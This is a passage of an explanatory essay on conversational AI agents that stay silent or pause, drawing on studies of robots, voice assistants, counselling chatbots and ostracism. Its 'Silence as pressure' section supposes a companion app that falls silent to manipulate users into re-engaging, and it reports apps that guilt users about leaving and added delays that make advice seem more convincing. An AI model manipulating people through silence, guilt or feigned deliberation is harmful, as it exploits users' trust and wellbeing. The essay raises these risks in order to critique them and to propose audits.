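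In one museum recording, a visitor whom the researchers call Tom leans towards Pepper, says goodbye and wishes it a good day. Pepper asks whether he has to leave. Tom apologizes and says he does, and Pepper says "understood" and raises its fist. Tom hesitantly raises his fist too and says "salut" ("bye"), and the two wish each other a good day. Pepper responds to Tom's good wishes, like any other speech, and asks again whether he has to leave. He says yes, loudly, then repeats his answer using Pepper's verb. Pepper says "alright" and starts the same arm movements again. Tom says "salut" once more and Pepper replies "hello", perhaps because "salut" can mean either "hello" or "bye". Tom and his companion Ana walk out while the robot waves.

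Pepper treated each goodbye as something new to answer, so Tom could end the conversation only by ignoring the robot.

Tom and Ana spoke to each other so softly that the researchers' microphones barely caught them. Three card players using ChatGPT went further and communicated partly in silence. Cédric, a beginner, held the phone while ChatGPT explained the rules. When he asked how many cards each player should get, his friend Guillaume held up three fingers and silently mouthed "trois". ChatGPT recommended ten. Another player, Adrien, whispered "ten cards?", and Guillaume shook his head and mouthed "trois" again. Cédric then told ChatGPT that they preferred three. ChatGPT said three was perfect to start with, and Adrien laughed almost inaudibly. None of them tried to hide their gestures from the phone's camera, since only speech triggered a reply.

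Emma, who had never used a voice agent and has lost her central vision, wanted ChatGPT to read her a newspaper article. At the pauses she said "yes", "alright" or "OK", as people do when they are listening. Each time, ChatGPT started its next sentence, broke off, and usually responded with something like "exactly!" before carrying on. After the fifth interruption, Emma twisted her mouth and clicked her tongue, apparently annoyed with herself. She then learned to stay silent at the pauses, and ChatGPT read for the remaining several minutes without breaking off.

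Close analysis of this kind can show what set off each reply and how people then changed their behavior. Emma's case is especially clear because the interruptions stopped when she stopped making listening sounds. But a few recordings can't show how common the behavior is or how much it bothers people, and Rudaz and colleagues say they have limited grounds for generalizing from single excerpts. Rudaz was also one of the card players, under the name Adrien, and the others knew he was studying how older people use voice agents.

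The recordings don't show that people would prefer a quieter agent either. An experiment by Żarkowski, which Rudaz and colleagues cite, comes closer to testing this. One version of a robot relied on speech alone, while the other also tracked where people were looking and let them talk to each other before it spoke again. People found the second version more cooperative, communicative and intuitive, although the gaze tracking may have helped in other ways.

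OpenAI has since replaced the voice system in these recordings with GPT-Live. An "OK" from Emma might no longer interrupt it, but people who have learned to whisper around voice agents may keep doing so for a while.

### Pausing before a reply

In *Hear You in Silence*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a text agent that varies how long it waits before answering. They based its timing on ten YouTube videos of real or simulated counselling in English. In the videos, they found 289 points where the counsellor either used a silence or deliberately replied at once, and they sorted these points into five types.

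| Type | What the speaker has just done | Length of silence | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate response | Asked for information or an answer | None | 29% |
| Reflective silence | Shared an experience that needs acknowledgment | 1–2 seconds | 21% |
| Facilitative silence | Said something unclear, or trailed off | 2–3 seconds | 31% |
| Empathic silence | Expressed a strong feeling or a harsh belief about themselves | 2–15 seconds | 16% |
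| Holding space | Repeatedly shared something intensely painful | 3–16 seconds | 2% |

The evidence for the last type is thin. About six of the 289 cases are of this type, and five of them come from one video.

The agent always replies in the end, so none of these pauses is a declined turn. Some come after the agent has already written something. In a reflective silence, it writes something like "I see..." and then pauses, and before holding space it tells the user to take a deep breath. If the user writes nothing for 60 seconds, the agent sends a message such as "I'm still here if you want to continue." Someone who had typed "Hold on, let me think" would therefore still get a reply after a short delay, and another if they thought for more than a minute.

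Jiang and colleagues had 25 people talk to this agent and another 25 talk to an ordinary agent that replied as soon as it could. Both agents ran on GPT-4o. Each participant acted out two written scenarios, one about career problems and one about a relationship, for at least ten minutes each. In the career conversations, people rated the pausing agent's listening at 5.74 out of 7, compared with 5.05 for the ordinary agent. Their affective trust, or sense that the agent cared, was 5.45 for the pausing agent and 4.73 for the ordinary one.

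The next table gives another measure of these effects, calculated from the published test statistics. Each percentage is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the pausing agent gave a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group, counting ties as half. If pausing made no difference, it would be 50%.

| Rating | Career | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Listening quality | 70% | No significant difference |
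| Affective trust | 68% | No significant difference |
| Trust in the agent's competence | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Human-likeness | 71% | 67% |
| Smoothness | 67% | 71% |
| Interactivity | 77% | 74% |

These effects are moderate, and some may be due to chance. After a strict correction for the twelve comparisons, only the two results for interactivity would remain significant. The questionnaire measured interactivity with a single statement, that the chatbot's "response pace was interactive", which may have favored the agent whose pace visibly changed.

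The agents differed in their instructions as well as their timing. The pausing agent had instructions to acknowledge feelings or ask the user to say more, depending on the situation, while the ordinary one had a general instruction to be supportive. Jiang and colleagues found that the two agents' replies had similar content overall, but this comparison could easily miss a difference in tone or in how often replies ended with a question.

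Extra questions could also explain why people exchanged far more messages with the pausing agent. People also used more emotional words and more words like "I" and "my" with it, which Jiang and colleagues interpret as deeper self-disclosure. But these word counts are totals, so they would rise with the number of messages even if each message were no more personal. The average message was only slightly longer, at 19.9 words compared with 18.2.

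People often took the pauses as a sign of effort. One participant asked whether it was acceptable to check a partner's phone, and said the agent's advice against it was more convincing because it came slowly. Others were irritated or thought the system had stalled, and one forgot what they were about to say. A slow reply can also raise expectations that the answer fails to meet. In an earlier experiment by Park and colleagues, which Jiang and colleagues discuss, slower responses from an algorithm increased people's trust when its advice was accurate and reduced it when the advice was wrong.

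### When no reply comes

*Serious Play to Encourage Socialization between Unfamiliar Children* (2025) describes a LEGO robot that asked children to build things but couldn't converse with them. When it asked for a cool hat, a child might protest that they had already built two and ask what else it wanted. In exchanges like this, children often banged on the robot's head or poked its eyes. Its human-sounding voice had led them to expect a conversation, and they noticed when it didn't answer their questions.

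Psychologists have run more controlled tests of the effects of being ignored, which they call ostracism. In an experiment by Smith and Williams, described by the psychology news site PsyPost, participants exchanged text messages with two people who were secretly working for the researchers. Participants who stopped getting replies for eight minutes reported a lower sense of belonging, control, self-esteem and meaningful existence than those who kept getting them.

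People can feel excluded even when they know that a machine is ignoring them. *Mobile Health Interventions* describes an experiment by Zadro and colleagues in which participants played catch on a screen with two other characters, who soon stopped throwing them the ball. Participants felt angry and excluded even when the researchers had told them that a computer controlled the characters and followed a fixed script. In *Who Ignores You Matters*, 117 people took part in a simulated manufacturing task with a human, a humanoid robot or an industrial robot as their coworker. Here too, being ignored threatened basic needs such as belonging.

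The effects of ostracism can be very large. Researchers often measure them with *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group, and usually call 0.8 large. *Ostracism affects children’s behavioral reactivity and gaze cueing of attention* reports how threatened people felt their basic needs were after exclusion, with a *d* of 2.14 for adults, 1.69 for ten-year-olds, and no clear effect for six-year-olds. *Effects of experimental ostracism on cortisol, autonomic regulation, and affective states* reports a smaller *d* of 0.91, on a similar scale, after an in-person ball game.

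A chatbot that doesn't answer one remark would presumably have a much smaller effect. The people in these experiments were left out repeatedly, usually while others in the group got attention, and didn't know why. In many of the robot experiments listed in *Beyond Attention* (2025), robots also exclude someone from a group. In a private chat, nobody else gets the reply, and our trip planner has asked for time to think.

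None of these experiments tested a chatbot that declines a turn and then answers the next message. *Ostracism via virtual chat room* (Donate, Marques and colleagues, 2017) varied the share of messages that each participant received in a group chat, using levels of 15% and 33%. A similar study could vary how often an agent stays silent, and compare silence after a question with silence after "thanks" or "let me think".

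Silence may also be less hurtful than an explicit refusal. In a preregistered experiment with 211 people, Lutz et al. compared social media users who were ignored, openly rejected or included. Rejection threatened belonging and self-esteem more than being ignored did, but the two threatened people's sense of control equally. Developers therefore can't assume that a refusal is always kinder than silence, although it at least shows the user that the system is working.

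### A choice, a delay or a crash

When a friend hears a question and doesn't answer, we usually assume they chose not to. A machine's silence might be a choice, but it might also mean the reply is still coming, the message never arrived, or the software has crashed.

Even an ordinary failure to hear can have several causes. *What Can You Say to a Robot?* (2025) reports 34 cases in which a robot taking orders didn't pick up the customer's speech at all. Some customers may have spoken too quietly or before the robot was listening, or the microphone may have failed. Customers hear the same silence whether they should speak up, wait a moment before trying again, or find a human.

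Giving an agent the option to stay silent makes faults harder to recognize. Suppose faults leave five messages in every thousand unanswered. If the agent never declines a turn, every silence is a fault. If it also declines 45 turns in every thousand, only one silence in ten is a fault, and users who have learned that silence is usually deliberate will take longer to notice a fault.

Always answering direct questions would solve much of this problem without any signal on the screen, because the user would know that silence after a question means a delay or a fault, and could try again. After "Hold on, let me think", the user may not need to know whether the silence is deliberate, provided the agent answers when they come back. The rule is less helpful for remarks that could be questions, such as "I wonder if the coast road is open", so an agent may still need a way to show that it is quiet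 on purpose.

The "read" mark in messaging apps is one candidate. It would show our trip planner that the message had arrived, but it could also make a silence feel worse, since the sender would know that the recipient had seen the message and not replied. Lynden and Rasmussen (2017) link read receipts between people to anxiety, more frequent checking of the app and strategies for avoiding the receipts. Hoyle, Das and colleagues (2017), who surveyed 402 senders and 316 recipients, also examined recipients' loss of privacy, which matters less when the recipient is an agent. A developer would also have to decide what "read" means. If the software adds the mark when a message arrives, the mark will look the same whether the model then declines to reply or crashes. The mark would be more informative if the software added it only after the model had decided whether to reply.

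A voice agent could use a small light to show that it is listening. The light would take almost no attention and add nothing to the conversation, but it would show only what the developer had connected it to. If it shows that the microphone is on, it will stay lit even after a model like Moshi has broken down and fallen silent. It might also remind people that the device can hear them, and so encourage the whispering that Rudaz and colleagues observed.

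An emoji reaction, which ChatGPT could use in its group chats, is better evidence that the model has processed a particular message. But while a thumbs-up is harmless after "let me think", it could seem to approve a dangerous plan, as a stray "mhm" could. In a group, a reaction may also send everyone a notification. If another agent's software treats the reaction as a message, the two agents could keep responding to each other endlessly, which silence was supposed to prevent.

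A status message can be more precise than a symbol, but people don't always believe it. Jiang and colleagues used a status bar with messages such as "Assistant is reflecting quietly" and "Assistant is in holding space". Some participants still thought the system was loading and that the message was an excuse. They had some reason to be suspicious, because the "reflection" was the software holding back its reply for a set time. "Waiting for you" would have been more accurate, and probably more useful to someone who had asked for time.

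The agent could also stay silent and give its reason only if the user asks. This has no drawback when the user doesn't mind the silence, and a reply to "Are you there?" immediately shows that the system hasn't crashed. But a user who assumes the system is broken may leave without asking. The software should record the reason when the agent decides to stay silent, because a model asked later may generate a false one.

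All these signals partly serve as a reply, but a steady light or a small mark beside the user's own message is easy to ignore, unlike an "Okay". An animated status bar that appears after every remark would lose most of this advantage. After asking for time, the planner probably needs one discreet signal and then nothing until they write again.

### Help that never arrives

The most obvious ethical objection is that an agent that can stay silent will sometimes withhold help that someone needs. A user can repeat a question that goes unanswered, but someone who mentions in passing that they have doubled their medication may not know to ask about it. If the agent decides the remark needs no answer, the user misses a warning that even a mediocre system that always answers might have given.

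A rule about direct questions doesn't cover this case. By Horvitz's calculation, the agent should speak even when fairly unsure, but the full-duplex models that Peng and colleagues tested rarely warned anyone. It would therefore be reasonable to let an agent stay silent when a user asks for time or says thanks, long before trusting it to ignore remarks about someone's health.

### Silence as care

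The strongest case for silence comes from work on emotional support. In *Silent Connection*, Vafafar, Joel-Edgar and colleagues (2026) argue that designers of mental-health chatbots mostly treat empathy as a quality of the system's words, such as a warm tone, and should also treat it as care, which depends partly on when the system holds back. Someone who has just described a bereavement may need time to feel and think, and a quick reply full of suggestions can overload them or steer them towards an interpretation that isn't their own.

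Vafafar and colleagues draw on care ethics, which treats caring as a practice with responsibilities, so their argument doesn't require the chatbot to feel anything. On this view, a silence counts as care only if it responds to the person's needs, doesn't abandon them, and lets them correct it when they find it unhelpful. They judge a silence by whether it leaves the person safer and more in control.

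The same paper explains why this is difficult for a chatbot. A friend who sits quietly beside someone shows attention through posture, gaze and breathing. A chatbot has none of these, so a user may reasonably take its silence to mean that it has failed or doesn't care. Jiang and colleagues warn that in a crisis, a long pause could feel like abandonment.

Vafafar and colleagues propose "accountable silence", in which the system gives a minimal cue such as "take your time, I'm here", lets the user control the pace, and switches to seeking help when there are signs of risk. The cue is itself a message, so the agent still takes a turn before going silent. It then doesn't follow up with advice or respond to every half-finished thought.

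That seems a sensible compromise, but the paper is an argument about design and includes no test with users. The experiment by Jiang and colleagues can't substitute for one, because its participants were acting out someone else's problems and the agent always replied. Their software also chose the "holding space" pause only eight times in 426 turns. Two researchers judged all eight choices correct, but that is little evidence of how the software would respond to a person in real distress.

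Like Claude's exception for users at risk, all this works only if the system recognizes danger. A mental-health chatbot should therefore probably answer any disclosure that might indicate danger, even if only briefly, and stay silent only when someone has asked for time or clearly wants to keep talking.

### Silence as pressure

People also use silence to hurt or control each other. *Silence* (Kafaee, Kouchakzadeh and Gharibzadeh, 2022) lists threats, insults and commands among the things a person can convey by saying nothing. An agent could hurt or control people this way without intending anything, if its training rewarded the results.

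A companion app could stay silent when its user says they are going out with friends. If the user wrote again to ask what was wrong, the app's measured engagement would rise. There is no published evidence that any app does this, but experiments on ostracism suggest that it might work. Lutz et al. found that people who had been ignored behaved more prosocially afterwards, while people who had been rejected tended to withdraw. A company trying to keep its users might therefore find silence more effective than an angry message.

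A pause can also be manipulative if it gives a false impression of thought. The participant who found slow advice more convincing was responding partly to a delay the software had added. The advice was probably sound, but the same delay could make an advertisement or a bad investment tip more persuasive. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that techniques that build trust can be used to manipulate people, and suggest limiting content, auditing regularly and asking for users' consent.

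Agents can manipulate people with words too. De Freitas and colleagues found that companion apps made users feel guilty about leaving. Removing the option of silence therefore wouldn't stop a company that wanted to manipulate its users. But silence is harder to audit, because an inspector can search a log for guilt-tripping messages but not for replies that users expected and never got. Companies could make abuse less likely by never rewarding an agent for messages that follow its own silences, and by letting users turn off its option to stay silent.

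### Whose silence is normal?

People may react differently to the same silence because its usual length and meaning vary between cultures. *Hear You in Silence* combines pause lengths from English-language counselling videos with ratings from participants who all had an East Asian cultural background. Jiang and colleagues caution that pauses that signal respect in one culture may suggest indifference or disagreement in another.

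A developer could let users choose how long the agent waits, or have the agent learn this from their behavior. Letting users choose is safer, because software can also easily misinterpret their silence. *Automating silence?* (Language on the Move, 2025), by the linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro, describes VioGén, an algorithm that estimates the risk that victims of domestic violence in parts of Spain will be attacked again. Victims may be too embarrassed to answer some questions, such as one about the attacker's drug use. The algorithm treats their silence as the absence of a "yes" and can underestimate the risk. Rodriguez Louro writes that this has contributed to multiple deaths.

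In that case the machine misinterpreted the person's silence. A conversational agent could make a similar mistake if it assumed that users who don't complain are happy to be left alone, since someone who feels ignored may stop writing instead of complaining.

### Nothing to quote

A user can quote a wrong written answer and hold the company responsible for it, but silence leaves no such evidence. If a user writes "I'll take two more tablets, then" and the agent doesn't respond, the user may take this as agreement, which is one of the interpretations of silence that Kafaee and colleagues list. The company can reply that its agent never recommended the tablets, and nobody can tell from the conversation whether the model approved, missed the danger or never received the message.

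The software could log every declined turn, including the message, the time, the component that made the decision and any reason it output. This is easy for a text agent, which usually makes one decision per message, but harder for a full-duplex model like Moshi, which chooses between speech and silence 12.5 times per second and outputs no reasons. A developer could still record how long each silence lasted and what the user said just before and during it.

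Such a record would help an investigator after something had gone wrong, but users would benefit more if they could see it themselves. When a user taps a message, the chat might show a faint "no reply needed" beside it, with a button to request a reply anyway. Users could then challenge a silence while a reply would still be useful, and the company could directly count the times its agent should have spoken.
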